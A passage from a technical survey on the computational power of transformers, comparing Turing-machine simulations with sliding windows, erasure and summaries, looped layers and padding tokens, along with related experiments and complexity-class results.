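These rough figures, which leave out constant factors, add up to about 60 queue steps per operation, compared with up to 999 for a single ring. In general, a transfer into level i takes about Bⁱ steps and happens at most once every Bⁱ⁻¹ operations. Each level therefore adds about B steps per operation on average, where B is about s(n)^(1/m).

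Each token adds one entry to every queue, so every queue must advance by one place at each step. Li and Wang call such a machine synchronous. It can move symbols between two levels only when the right places in both queues reach the front at the same time. To arrange this, Li and Wang make each queue's length a multiple of the lengths of the queues below it, split each level into two half-queues, and add a buffer queue.

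The machine needs the buffer when it refills level 1. Suppose level 2 contains 30 symbols. The machine needs the last ten, but it can't tell which those are until it reaches the first free place, so it copies every symbol into level 1 as it goes. When symbols 11 to 20 arrive, the machine moves symbols 1 to 10 to the buffer to make room, and it does the same with symbols 11 to 20 when symbols 21 to 30 arrive. When it reaches the free place, level 1 contains symbols 21 to 30, and the machine copies the other 20 from the buffer back to level 2.

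### How the exponent depends on heads and layers

Each tape needs two stacks, each stack has m levels, and each level consists of three queues, so a machine with k tapes needs 6km queues. In the transformer, each token holds the machine's state and one entry for every queue. Each queue also needs its own attention head, which reads the front of the queue from the token at a fixed distance.

The heads can be in the same layer or in different ones. If K is the number of heads per layer times the number of layers, then K = 6km, and the number of tokens per Turing machine step is on the order of

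s(n)^(1/m) = s(n)^(6k/K)

With two tapes, c = 0.1 requires K = 120, for example 12 heads in each of 10 layers. Doubling K halves the exponent. A smaller exponent requires a larger network, but the network's size doesn't depend on the input.

The constant factors are large, however. With 1,000 cells and c = 0.1, there are ten levels and B is 2. By the same rough count as in the table, each level takes about four queue steps per operation, for a total of 40 instead of 2. A million Turing machine steps would then take at least 40 million tokens, still far fewer than a billion. More heads would not help, because B cannot fall below 2 and ten levels can already hold the whole stack. Li and Wang leave open whether a constant number of tokens per step is possible with constant bit-size and a window proportional to s(n).

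### Attention at geometric distances

In this construction, the heads attend only to positions at fixed distances back, roughly B, B², B³ and so on up to the length of the window. Large language models have thousands of attention heads in total. For K = 6,000 and two tapes, B is 2 for any space bound up to 2⁵⁰⁰, so the distances are powers of two. Li and Wang focus on two tapes because a two-tape machine can simulate one with more tapes with only a logarithmic slowdown.

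A decoder that attends to the tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places back makes about 20 comparisons per head in a window of a million tokens, whereas full attention makes a million. Engineers have tried similar patterns in LogSparse Transformers and PowerAttention. Li and Wang's theorem shows that such sparse attention is enough for general computation, with a small loss of speed. It doesn't show that a trained model would perform as well with sparse attention as with full attention, because the weights in the proof are constructed rather than trained.

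Fixed distances also make the token count a better measure of work. To imitate this decoder, a Turing machine needs only the fronts of K queues for each token, not all the earlier text. It can keep a queue on two tapes, appending new entries to one and taking old entries from the other. Whenever the second tape runs out, the machine copies the first onto it in reverse order. Each entry moves once, so each queue operation takes constant time on average. For decoders built this way, the number of tokens and the number of Turing machine steps therefore differ by a factor of at most about s(n)^c in either direction, rather than quadratically.

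### A space bound known in advance

Both constructions depend on positional encodings that contain the space bound. The head that reads the front of a queue needs the queue's length, which depends on s(n). For a longer input, a formula gives the new encoding, and all the trained parameters stay the same. Li and Wang can call the bit-size constant because they count the encoding as part of the architecture, not as a parameter. Cui and colleagues dispute whether a transformer whose window grows with the input still counts as a single model.

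A bound fixed in advance also has practical drawbacks. It has to cover the worst input of each length, so the window may be far longer than most inputs need. For many programs, nobody knows a good bound. If the bound is too low, the tape outgrows the queue and the simulation fails.

*Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (Li, Mao and Teng, 2026) removes this requirement with a decoder that has no positional encoding. Without one, attention cannot distinguish the oldest token from any other, and the decoder can only count how often each symbol occurs in the window. But it can still identify which symbol has just left the window by comparing the counts before and after it leaves.

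Suppose the queue is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, which has three zeros (odd) and two ones (even). When the front entry slides out, the window contains 0, 0, 1, 0, with three zeros and one 1. The number of ones has changed from even to odd, so the missing entry was a 1. The decoder only needs to store whether each count was odd or even, which takes one bit per symbol and fits in its latest token.

Attention computes averages, so the decoder must also turn proportions into counts. To do this, it keeps exactly one special marker in the window. If the window has m tokens, the marker's share is 1/m, and dividing another symbol's share by 1/m gives the number of times that symbol occurs. When the marker slides out, the decoder writes a new one.

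Each token also contains a control bit that determines whether the oldest token leaves the window or stays. If it stays, the window grows by one token. The window starts at the length of the input and grows only when the simulated queue does, so it adapts to the space the machine uses on that input.

This flexibility has two drawbacks. The division requires numbers with about log S bits, where S is the longest window in the run, so precision is no longer constant. Li and colleagues note that a network with a built-in operation for telling odd from even would avoid this growth in precision. The decoder also simulates a single queue, so it again needs on the order of t · s tokens. It is an open question whether a decoder without positional encodings can be faster.

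### Information from outside the window

The two papers by Li and Wang define the window slightly differently. In the paper on WINDOW and SPACE, the next token depends only on the last s tokens. In the paper on faster simulation, each position can attend only to the last s positions. The two definitions agree with one layer but can differ with several. A decoder with a cache doesn't recompute its keys and values when the window moves, so they may contain information about tokens that are no longer in the window.

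Each layer can carry information forward by w − 1 positions, where w is the length of the window. After L layers, a vector can depend on L(w − 1) + 1 positions. *Mistral 7B* (2023) describes a language model with 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, and gives its theoretical reach as about 131,000 tokens.

DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested whether trained models use this. They gave five models a text containing a secret code, limited the cache to 512 positions, and asked for the code after it had left the cache. The models chose among four answers, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Shortly after the code had left, Muse Glimmer 30B was right 100% of the time, Mistral 7B 97%, Llama 3.1 8B 82%, and two smaller Qwen models 47% and 32%. When the models had to recompute everything from the last 512 tokens, their accuracy was close to chance.

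Less of the information survived over longer distances. In the hardest test, the explanation of how to recognise the code came at least 512 tokens before the code itself, and both had left the cache by the end. Muse Glimmer's accuracy fell to 63% and Mistral's to 40%, while the other models scored close to chance. The explanation was never more than about 1,800 tokens back, although 32 layers with a cache of 512 positions could in theory reach more than 16,000. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) likewise notes that the effective reach grows much more slowly than the number of layers times the window, and is biased towards recent tokens.

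WINDOW equals SPACE under both definitions if the number of layers is fixed. The cache holds a constant number of bits for each layer at each position in the window, so a Turing machine can store all of it in a constant multiple of s(n) cells. The extra information from outside the window is already in the cache, so it doesn't add to the space.

If the number of layers grows with the input, however, the window alone understates the memory. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) uses a transformer that applies the same block L times before it writes a token and stores one queue entry in the cache for each application. With three applications per token, a window of three tokens can serve a queue of seven entries, because the two earlier tokens hold three entries each and the current token supplies the seventh. A machine with s(n) cells needs a window of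 only about s(n)/L tokens, provided that L isn't too large and the cache already contains the input at the start. The total number of cached values remains proportional to s(n), so cache size is a better measure of space than window length for such networks.

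## What is gained by erasing or summarising earlier tokens?

A sliding window drops its oldest token even if the computation will use it later, so Li and Wang's queue-based simulations write more than a constant number of tokens per Turing machine step. A decoder that can choose what to delete, and when, can keep its text about as short as the tape while writing only a constant number of tokens per step.

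### Erasing finished work

The method in *PENCIL* works like a function call in a computer program, which returns a result and frees the memory it used. The decoder has three extra tokens. One opens a piece of intermediate work, one separates the work from its result, and one closes it. With ⟨, / and ⟩ for these markers, the reduction rule is

C ⟨ T / A ⟩ ⇒ C A

After every new token, a simple program outside the network checks whether the text ends in this pattern. If it does, the program deletes the work T and the three markers and keeps the earlier text C and the result A. T can't contain an opening marker, so the program always deletes the innermost piece of work, and pieces can be nested.

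Suppose the question F is whether some value of x makes "x OR y" true for every y. The decoder tries 0 before 1.

| Text up to the closing marker | Text after erasing |
|---|---|
| F ⟨ x=0 ⟨ y=0 / no ⟩ | F ⟨ x=0 no |
| F ⟨ x=0 no / no ⟩ | F no |
| F no ⟨ x=1 ⟨ y=0 / yes ⟩ | F no ⟨ x=1 yes |
| F no ⟨ x=1 yes ⟨ y=1 / yes ⟩ | F no ⟨ x=1 yes yes |
| F no ⟨ x=1 yes yes / yes ⟩ | F no yes |

The value x = 1 works, so the answer is yes. Counting "x=0" as one token, the decoder has written 25 tokens, but the text after F was never longer than nine. With n variables, a full search may try 2ⁿ combinations, all of which stay in the text unless the decoder erases them. Erasing leaves only the current branch, whose length is proportional to n.

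Deleting T leaves the cached keys and values of C valid, because they depend only on tokens before T. The network must recompute the keys and values of A, because it first computed them while T was still visible.

The result A may itself begin with an opening marker. The rule then becomes

C ⟨ T / ⟨ T′ ⟩ ⇒ C ⟨ T′

and replaces a long piece of work T with a shorter version T′, from which the decoder continues. Programmers call the corresponding technique tail recursion.

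### When to summarise

*PENCIL*'s main theorem uses this second form of the rule. For every Turing machine, some transformer of fixed size produces the same output. On an input where the machine takes t steps and uses s cells, the transformer generates on the order of t tokens in total, and its text is never longer than a constant multiple of s.

The decoder writes one token per step, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, and occasionally replaces the whole text with a summary of the machine's state, tape and head position. The summary consists of ordinary step tokens that write the tape's contents from left to right, as if onto a blank tape, and then return the head to its correct cell. The decoder can therefore continue as before by looking up the latest write to each cell.

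The number of extra tokens depends on how often the decoder summarises. Suppose a Turing machine runs for a million steps and uses 1,000 tape cells, and each summary takes 1,000 tokens.

| Steps between summaries | Tokens in total | Longest text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 million | 2,001 |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.01 million | 102,000 |
| No summaries | 1 million | 1 million |

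*PENCIL*'s decoder summarises its text once the text is more than twice as long as the summary would be. By then it has simulated roughly as many steps as the summary will take tokens, so writing summaries about doubles the total number of tokens generated. The interval between summaries grows with the tape, and the decoder does not need to know the space bound in advance.

The proof assumes averaging hard attention, position vectors that contain the position number itself, and feed-forward units that can multiply two values. It also describes the simulation in detail only for machines with one tape, which can be much slower than machines with several.

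With polynomially long texts, this method solves every problem in PSPACE, as a polynomial window does. If P differs from NP, ordinary chains of polynomial length are too short to solve satisfiability. *PENCIL* argues that they must be exponentially long, but it assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which 3-SAT takes exponential time. The k-SAT algorithm of October 2026, whose running time Fortnow gives in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, takes less than exponential time and refutes the hypothesis, so that argument no longer holds.

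### Can a model learn to erase?

*PENCIL* tested its method by training small transformers to imitate the recorded steps of standard search algorithms on three kinds of puzzle: 3-SAT formulas, formulas with "for all" and "there exists", and Einstein's puzzle, in which clues determine who lives in which house and owns which pet. The models had 10.6 million parameters for the formulas and 25.2 million for Einstein's puzzle, all with a window of 2,048 tokens. The comparison models wrote the same steps and markers but never erased anything. Each accuracy figure comes from 100 new problems.

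| | 3-SAT, 10 variables | "For all" and "there exists", 10 variables | Einstein's puzzle, 5 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest text without erasing | 13,804 | 151,661 | 151,192 |
| Longest text with erasing | 2,507 | 649 | 3,335 |
| Accuracy without a chain of thought | 51% | 66% | – |
| Accuracy with an ordinary chain | 50% | 73% | 25% |
| Accuracy with erasing | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the formulas and 20% on the puzzle. For the ordinary chain on the second task, the paper reports 73% in its results table but 61% in its text, though the gap is large with either figure.

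Much of the gap comes from the fixed window. The researchers cut off texts that did not fit in it, and ordinary chains for large problems were far too long. On smaller problems, ordinary chains did just as well, with 99% accuracy on 3-SAT with six variables and on Einstein's puzzle with three houses. But erasing also helped when the window was unlimited. On formulas with three to six variables, models that erased tokens reached high accuracy with less computation during training, since each new token attended to a shorter text.

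The training examples already had the markers in the right places, so the models learned to imitate a good schedule for erasing rather than to find one. On the five-house puzzle, only 78% of the generated steps matched the recorded ones, so some correct answers probably came from runs that departed from the algorithm.

### Summarised chain of thought

Brösamle and Eckstein study a simpler scheme, which they call summarised chain of thought. The decoder writes a segment of text that ends in either the answer or a summary. After a summary, the next segment starts from that summary alone. *InftyThink* uses almost the same scheme but keeps the original input in the context for every segment.

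Their May 2026 paper proves that a softmax decoder with low precision can simulate any multi-tape Turing machine this way. Each summary lists the tape cells in order, marks the heads and ends with the machine's state. The decoder writes a new summary when its work since the last one is about three times as long as that summary. If the machine uses s cells and runs for t steps on an input of length n, each segment has at most 8(s + 3) tokens, and all segments together have at most 8t + 2n + 4. With 1,000 cells, a million steps and an input of 1,000 symbols, that is at most 8,024 tokens per segment and about eight million in total.

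The network's depth and vector length still have to grow, but only with the logarithm of the largest space it must handle. For 1,000 cells, the hard-attention version of the construction has 43 layers, however long the machine runs. Without summaries, the corresponding construction needs 63 layers for a million steps and 88 for a billion. Using softmax with rounded attention weights doubles these layer counts. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a network with the 96 layers of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could handle machines with about 8,000 cells, provided their transition tables are small enough.

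Summaries also bring the decoder's total work closer to the Turing machine's. Each new token attends to on the order of s earlier tokens instead of up to t, so the number of comparisons falls from about t² to about t · s. In the example, the number falls from a trillion to a billion, ignoring constant factors.

### The Sudoku experiment

The theorem covers what a transformer can do with suitable weights, so Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether trained models follow the same pattern. In the earlier Sudoku experiment, six-layer models with ordinary chains failed on long searches. The researchers trained models of the same size on searches split into segments of about 512 tokens, each with a summary containing the given digits and the choices on the current search path. With summaries, six layers were enough to solve the puzzles reliably, and adding more layers helped little.

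This fits the prediction that a model with summaries needs to grow with space rather than time, but Merrill and Sabharwal's and *PENCIL*'s theorems, which assume higher precision, would predict the same. The results for ordinary chains support Brösamle and Eckstein's account, because adding two layers helped and using more precise numbers did not. They caution, though, that six layers might succeed with longer training and other settings.

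The theorem also suggests that a model that has learned to update its summaries should handle much longer runs if the space needed stays the same. A 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, trained only on puzzles that took up to 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which take one million to nine million tokens. A model trained on puzzles that took up to 2,048 tokens solved 69 of those 100.

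Mistakes in a summary are dangerous because the model has only that summary to work from in the next segment. The hardest searches each take at least about 2,000 segments, so solving 92 of 100 means that fewer than one segment in 20,000 contained a fatal error. Sudoku suits this method well because hard and easy puzzles need about the same space. The experiment doesn't test problems whose summaries grow.

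### The main simulations compared

The table draws on comparisons by Brösamle and Eckstein, Li and Wang, and Zhou and Lu. Its entries omit constant factors and apply when t is at least the input length. The exponent c can be any positive number, and L is the number of times a looped transformer applies its block per token.

| Construction | Bits per number | Entries per vector | Window or longest text | Tokens per Turing machine step |
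|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | log t | Fixed | t | 1 |
| Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal | s | Fixed | t | 1 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | log t | Fixed | t | 1 |
| Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma | Fixed | log t | t log t | log t |
| *Ask, and it shall be given* | log t | Fixed | t log t | log t |
| *PENCIL* | log s | Fixed | s | Constant |
| Li and Wang, one queue | Fixed | Fixed | s | s |
| Li and Wang, several queues | Fixed | Fixed | s | s^c |
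| *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* | t | Fixed | Exponential in t | Exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, no summaries | log log t | log t | t | Constant |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, summaries | log log s | log s | s | Constant |
| Zhou and Lu | Fixed | Fixed | s/L | s^c/L |

Li and Wang list *PENCIL*'s precision as log t. Brösamle and Eckstein's figure of log s fits the construction better, because only the text that remains after erasing needs position numbers.

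Only Zhou and Lu's looped transformer combines fixed precision and fixed width with a window no longer than order s and a constant number of tokens per step. It does so when L is about s^c, but it then has to apply its block about s^c times for every token. Pérez and colleagues and Merrill and Sabharwal keep the whole run in the window, and Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal also store the tape in the digits of their numbers. Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma need position vectors that encode an entire circuit. *Ask, and it shall be given* gives a single transformer that can run any machine described in its prompt, with a logarithmic slowdown. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* uses softmax and a fixed network, but its runs are exponentially long.

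Li and Wang's queues use a fixed network but write extra tokens, and their window must be sized for the most space that any input of that length could need. *PENCIL* and summarised chains adapt to each input, but they rely on an outside program to edit the text. *PENCIL* also needs hard attention and growing precision, while Brösamle and Eckstein's construction needs a deeper and wider network for larger spaces. Zhou and Lu shorten the window by moving memory into the cache, which must hold the input when the run begins.

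## What if the steps are taken inside the network instead of in written tokens?

Nearly every construction so far advances its computation by writing tokens. A network can also take more steps before it writes anything by passing its vectors through more layers, so depth acts as a second kind of running time.

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't take more of these steps on longer inputs. A looped transformer can, by repeating the same block of layers more times. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies a version with a few initial layers, a block that runs about log n times on inputs of length n, and a few final layers. The number of parameters stays the same however many times the block runs.

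Suppose a block of eight layers runs ten times on a text of 1,000 tokens. The data pass through 80 layers in sequence, and each layer updates all 1,000 vectors at once, because the new vectors depend only on those from the layer below. A decoder can't compute written tokens in parallel like this, because it needs each new token as input before it can start on the next. An eight-layer decoder that writes ten tokens also goes through 80 layers in sequence, but with a cache it computes only one vector at each layer. The loop therefore does about 1,000 times as much work in the same number of sequential layers. Xu and Sato argue that the delay is still similar, because most of a decoding step's time goes into fetching stored data.

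### Composing an automaton's steps in a tree

A decoder that writes down an automaton's states needs about n tokens to process n input symbols. The logarithmic-depth method mentioned earlier needs no chain of thought, because it combines the effects of neighbouring stretches of the input in stages. A looped transformer can run this method with about log n passes through a single block.

An automaton can track a lamp with the commands *on*, *off*, *flip* and *wait*, and accept if the lamp is on at the end. Each command is a function from the lamp's old state to its new one, and so is any series of commands. For example, *on* followed by *flip* always leaves the lamp off. A series of any length is equivalent to one of only four functions: always on, always off, flip and keep. A feed-forward network can store the results of all 16 ways to combine two of these functions.

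At first, every position is active and holds the function for its own symbol. In each round, every second active position fetches the function held by the active position before it and combines it with its own. These positions stay active, and the others become inactive. After ℓ rounds, the active positions are the multiples of 2^ℓ, and each holds the combined function for the 2^ℓ symbols ending at its position.

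If the input's length is not a power of two, some positions near the end are never paired. An end marker collects their functions. When the last active position is about to drop out, the marker retrieves that position's function and puts it in front of what it has already collected. The table shows the input *on, flip, flip, flip, wait, flip*.

| Round | Active positions and their functions | End marker |
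|---|---|---|
| Start | 1: always on; 2, 3, 4: flip; 5: keep; 6: flip | keep |
| 1 | 2: always off; 4: keep; 6: flip | keep |
| 2 | 4: always off | flip |
| 3 | none | always on |

The lamp ends up on whatever its initial state, so the automaton accepts.

In each round, the network decides whether a position stays active by counting the active positions up to and including it. Attention computes this count as an average, the layer-norm hash turns the average into a code for the count, and seven layers divide the count by two. The position stays active if the remainder is 0. Merrill and Sabharwal fit each round into a block of eight layers and add nine final layers after the last round. For 1,000 symbols, the block runs ten times, so the data pass through 89 layers.

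If each round may have its own weights, the network doesn't have to calculate which positions are active, and 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. By this formula, an ordinary transformer with a fixed depth of 32 layers can recognize any regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers can do so on strings of up to 262,144. But the network's width depends on the automaton. With q states there can be as many as q^q different functions, which is 4 for two states and 10 billion for ten.

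### What extra depth adds

Extra depth also helps with directed graph connectivity. Like some regular languages, this problem is probably too hard for a fixed-depth transformer that answers without writing intermediate tokens. A looped transformer solves it in about log n passes, because each pass doubles the length of the paths it has checked.

The input lists, for every pair of points (i, j), whether an edge leads from i to j. It is followed by n³ blank tokens, one for each triple (i, k, j). In the first layer of the block, each blank token checks whether the network has found a path from i to k and one from k to j. In the second layer, the token for (i, j) checks whether both paths were found for any k. The first pass finds paths of up to two edges, the second up to four, and so on.

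The whole network has 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for a graph with n points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points. The number of blank tokens is the more demanding requirement, at about 2.1 million for 128 points. 80 layers would be enough for two billion points, but the network would need about 10²⁸ blank tokens.

Other ways of adding computation increase expressive power less. A decoder that writes only about log n tokens stays within TC0, and so does a fixed-depth transformer whose vectors grow polynomially with the input length.

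Merrill and Sabharwal also compared depth with width by training ordinary, unlooped transformers to multiply long series of permutations of five items, a standard example of a hard regular language. For each model they recorded the last position at which it was at least 95% accurate. Doubling the length a model could handle at this accuracy took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four layers per doubling in the construction with separate weights. Doubling the width added only about seven symbols. According to their fitted formulas, a model with six layers and vectors of 512 entries reaches this accuracy on up to about 23 symbols. Using four times as many layers raises the limit to about 310, while using vectors twice as long, which also roughly quadruples the number of weights in the layers, raises it to about 30.

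### Padding tokens

The blank tokens in the graph construction are called padding. They carry no information, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute. A chain of thought also adds positions, but the network has all the padding from the start and can process it in parallel.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many padding tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. Previously, TC0 was known only as an upper limit for such transformers. The proof assigns one padding token to each combination of positions that a logical statement refers to. For example, a transformer can check whether most pairs of positions in a string of n symbols hold the same symbol by using n² padding tokens, or a million for 1,000 symbols. The token for the pair (i, j) fetches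 both symbols and compares them, and another attention head averages the results. Statements about k positions at a time require nᵏ padding tokens, and such statements can express every problem in TC0.

Padding makes the computation wider, and looping makes it deeper. In the table, TCᵈ is the class of problems solved by circuits like those of TC0 but with depth proportional to (log n)ᵈ. NC is the union of these classes over all d and contains the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly.

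| Computation | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| Polynomial padding, fixed depth | TC0 |
| Polynomial padding, about log n loops | TC1 |
| Polynomial padding, about (log n)ᵈ loops | TCᵈ |
| Polynomial padding, any fixed power of log n loops | NC |
| Polynomially many written tokens | P |

The proof for loops builds on graph connectivity, which is one of the hardest problems in NL. A padded transformer of fixed depth can translate any other problem in NL into a graph connectivity problem, which about log n loops then solve. Merrill and Sabharwal repeat the argument with circuit evaluation, which extends the result to all of TCᵈ.

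The last two rows of the table differ unless NC equals P. If they differ, padding and looping of this kind cannot solve the hardest problems in P, such as deciding whether a set of Horn clauses can be satisfied, but a polynomially long chain of thought can. The written chain is slower because its steps must run one after another, which seems unavoidable for these problems.

These results assume averaging hard attention but don't depend much on it. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that the classes stay the same with softmax and with wider vectors, provided that each position has at least on the order of log n bits. Precision matters more, because keeping it constant removes the majority gates and shrinks the classes from TCᵈ to ACᵈ. The softmax networks in these theorems may differ from one input length to the next, as long as a simple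 procedure generates them. It is still unclear whether a single softmax network could do the same for all input lengths.

### Loops compared with written steps

Xu and Sato compare the two methods on computation graphs, in which each node is a simple operation on the results of earlier nodes. A chain of thought evaluates one node per token, so its length is proportional to the size of the graph. A loop evaluates all nodes on the same level together, so the number of loops is proportional to the graph's depth. Combining 1,024 items in a binary tree takes 1,023 operations on 10 levels, so it needs about 1,023 tokens or 10 loops. If every operation needs the result of the one before, the graph has as many levels as nodes, and looping doesn't reduce the number of steps.

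In deterministic computations, looped transformers are at least as powerful per step as chain of thought. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes a chain of thought as a loop that produces one new token in each iteration, and proves that a looped transformer can simulate it. The looped transformer needs spare positions to hold the results.

Xu and Sato prove that (log n)ᵏ loops are strictly more powerful than (log n)ᵏ tokens if TCᵏ⁻¹ differs from TCᵏ. A transformer can solve every problem in TCᵏ with that many loops, but only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹ with that many tokens. This is because a constant-depth circuit can reproduce log n tokens, as shown earlier, so the whole chain needs only (log n)ᵏ⁻¹ such circuits in a row. However, the comparison allows looped transformers to be very large, with vectors that grow polynomially with the input length, and allows a different transformer for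 each length.

Xu and Sato also trained small models on four problems that suit parallel computation. The table's chain-of-thought results come from the better of two training methods.

| Accuracy | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying elements of a group | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.4% | 100% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.7% | 47.6% | 82.5% |
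| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9% | 90.7% | 80.9% | 94.8% |

The looped models needed far fewer iterations, though 64 tokens did slightly better than eight loops on connectivity and clearly better on edit distance.

Written steps have the advantage on the approximate counting problems discussed earlier, under the same assumption about randomised approximation, because a decoder can sample its intermediate tokens. The looped models in the theorem sample only when they write output tokens, so the computation before each output token is deterministic. This argument would not apply to a loop that drew random numbers between iterations.

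### How much a loop can remember

The looped transformers discussed so far keep a vector at every position of the text, including the padding, so their memory grows with the input. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) studies a loop that keeps only a few vectors, called slots, from one iteration to the next. The slots can attend to the input in every iteration, but the network can't store anything at the input's positions.

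Let M be the number of bits in the slots. Eight slots with 512 entries of 16 bits each have M = 65,536. If the loop runs T times, a Turing machine can imitate it in space proportional to

M + log n + log T

The machine stores the slots and a counter for the iterations. To update a slot, it reads through the input three times, first to find the highest attention score, then to add up the exponentials of all the scores, and then to add up the weighted values. It recomputes each score when needed instead of storing it, and reuses the same workspace for every slot and iteration. A million iterations therefore add only about 20 bits for the counter.

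A loop whose slots hold only a power of log n bits is thus a small-space machine, even if it runs for polynomially many iterations. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in P need more space than any power of log n. If they are right, such a loop can't solve the hardest problems in P. A polynomially long chain of thought can solve them, because each new token adds to its memory. This limit doesn't apply to loops that keep a vector at every position.

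Zhang tested the idea on a task in which a model follows several chains of pointers through 16 cells and reports where each one ends. The models had between 1 and 16 slots and ran for 16 iterations. With fewer slots than chains, average accuracy was about 4%. A loop with a vector at every cell reached 99.9% on two, four and eight chains. The theorem doesn't predict this failure with too few slots, because a cell's number takes only four bits and a single slot had room for many of them. The experiment shows that these models used each slot for roughly one chain. Even with enough slots, some settings worked with one random starting point and failed with another.

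### Hiding steps between tokens

A looped decoder can also write a chain of thought that leaves out most of the steps. In Zhou and Lu's looped version of Li and Wang's queue simulation, each of the L applications of the block carries out one step of the queue machine, and the network writes only the state after the last one. With L = 3, the text might show the machine after steps 6, 9 and 12, while the states in between exist only as hidden vectors.

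Using L loops divides both the number of tokens and the context window by L. To simulate t steps of a Turing machine that uses s cells, the decoder writes about t · s^c/L tokens, where c is 1/k for some whole number k. L can't exceed a constant multiple of s^c, so even with the most loops allowed, the decoder still writes on the order of t tokens and can't do the entire computation within one token.

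The table shows the case s = 1,000,000 and c = ½, without constant factors.

| | L = 1 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per Turing machine step | 1,000 | 1 |
| Context window | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications of the block per Turing machine step | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Positions in the cache, counted once per loop | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only the visible quantities shrink.

Zhou and Lu don't count the work of loading the input into the cache before the run, and they don't prove that reading a prompt in the normal way would put the entries where each loop needs them. They also ran no experiments.

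Even so, the construction shows that the number of written tokens, which measures serial computation in a decoder of fixed depth, need not do so when the number of loops can vary. Two runs of a million tokens each may then differ a thousandfold in how many layers they pass through in sequence. Zhou and Lu conjecture that the same could happen in practical language models. They add that training a model to predict the next token gives it no direct guidance on the hidden steps, which may make them hard to learn when L is large.

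### What trained loops do

Looping already helps some trained models. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* reports that a language model that ran 12 layers twice answered 34.3% of mathematical word problems correctly, compared with 29.3% for a model with 24 separate layers and 26.7% for one that ran 12 layers once. The looped model was worse than the 24-layer model at recalling facts, where the number of parameters seems to matter more.

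However, further loops often add little. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) found that loops after the second changed a looped coding model's predictions much less. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) tested models on short programs such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B", where the model must trace D back to *apple*. The looped model Ouro-1.4B reliably followed 1.6 lines after two loops, 2.3 after three and 2.2 after four or five.

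The researchers then froze all the model's weights and trained a small add-on with 32,769 parameters for this task. With it, the model followed 60 lines after four loops and at least 160 after eight, although the training programs had at most 40 lines. The test was somewhat easier, with two chains to choose between instead of three, but that can't explain an improvement of this size. The add-on can't move information between positions, so the frozen layers must do most of the tracing.

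The model doesn't use the doubling method from the theorems, though. Its attention reached one, two, four and then five lines back over the four loops, so its progress per loop grew gradually instead of doubling. It also performed worse when it ran for many more loops than in training.

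## Do the results hold for one fixed, trained model?

A language model in everyday use has fixed weights, fixed numerical precision and a context window with a maximum length. Most of the simulations so far let the window, the precision or the network grow with the computation. Cui and colleagues argue that these proofs describe a family of models, with larger models for longer inputs. In their view, transformers are Turing-complete only if, for every Turing machine, one fixed system can imitate it on inputs of every length.

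Cui and colleagues compare the proofs with an old result about circuits. If a Turing machine solves a problem in T(n) steps, then for each input length n there is a circuit of size about T(n)² that solves it for inputs of that length. This doesn't make a single circuit as powerful as a Turing machine, because a longer input needs a new circuit. In their view, a proof that uses a larger window for longer inputs likewise doesn't show that a single transformer is as powerful as a Turing machine. All the earlier proofs they place in this group let the window grow, and only two keep the precision constant.

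### What a fixed window can do

Cui and colleagues define a fixed system as a transformer that reads at most N tokens, a decoding rule that picks the next token, and a context manager that stores the text and decides which tokens the transformer sees at each step. A manager that could run arbitrary programs would make any system Turing-complete, even with a useless transformer, so they allow the manager only simple operations, such as taking tokens from the front of a queue and adding tokens at the rear.

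One kind of manager feeds the input into the window from left to right, and the transformer replaces the window's contents with a short summary whenever the window is nearly full. The window holds the system's only record of the text it has read, and it has finitely many possible contents. The system is therefore a finite automaton and can recognise only regular languages.

Such a system can't recognise palindromes of every length. A window of a million tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 can store at most 16.6 million bits, so the system must fail on some binary palindromes whose halves are longer than that. The limit doesn't rule out recognising shorter ones. *PENCIL* and the summarised chains of Brösamle and Eckstein avoid the limit by letting the text between summaries grow with the space the computation needs.

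Another kind of manager uses a queue. The transformer reads the first N tokens of the stored text and writes one token. The manager adds that token to the end of the text, then deletes the first token. The stored text stays the same length as the input, so a Turing machine can imitate the whole system in linear space.

The converse holds even for a window of two tokens. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) prove in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a queue of this kind can carry out any Turing machine run that uses only the cells that hold its input. Cui and colleagues add that a transformer with one layer and two attention heads can implement any table that assigns a token to each pair of tokens. Fixed systems with this kind of manager therefore decide exactly the problems in SPACE(n).

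### Moving a tape head with a window of two tokens

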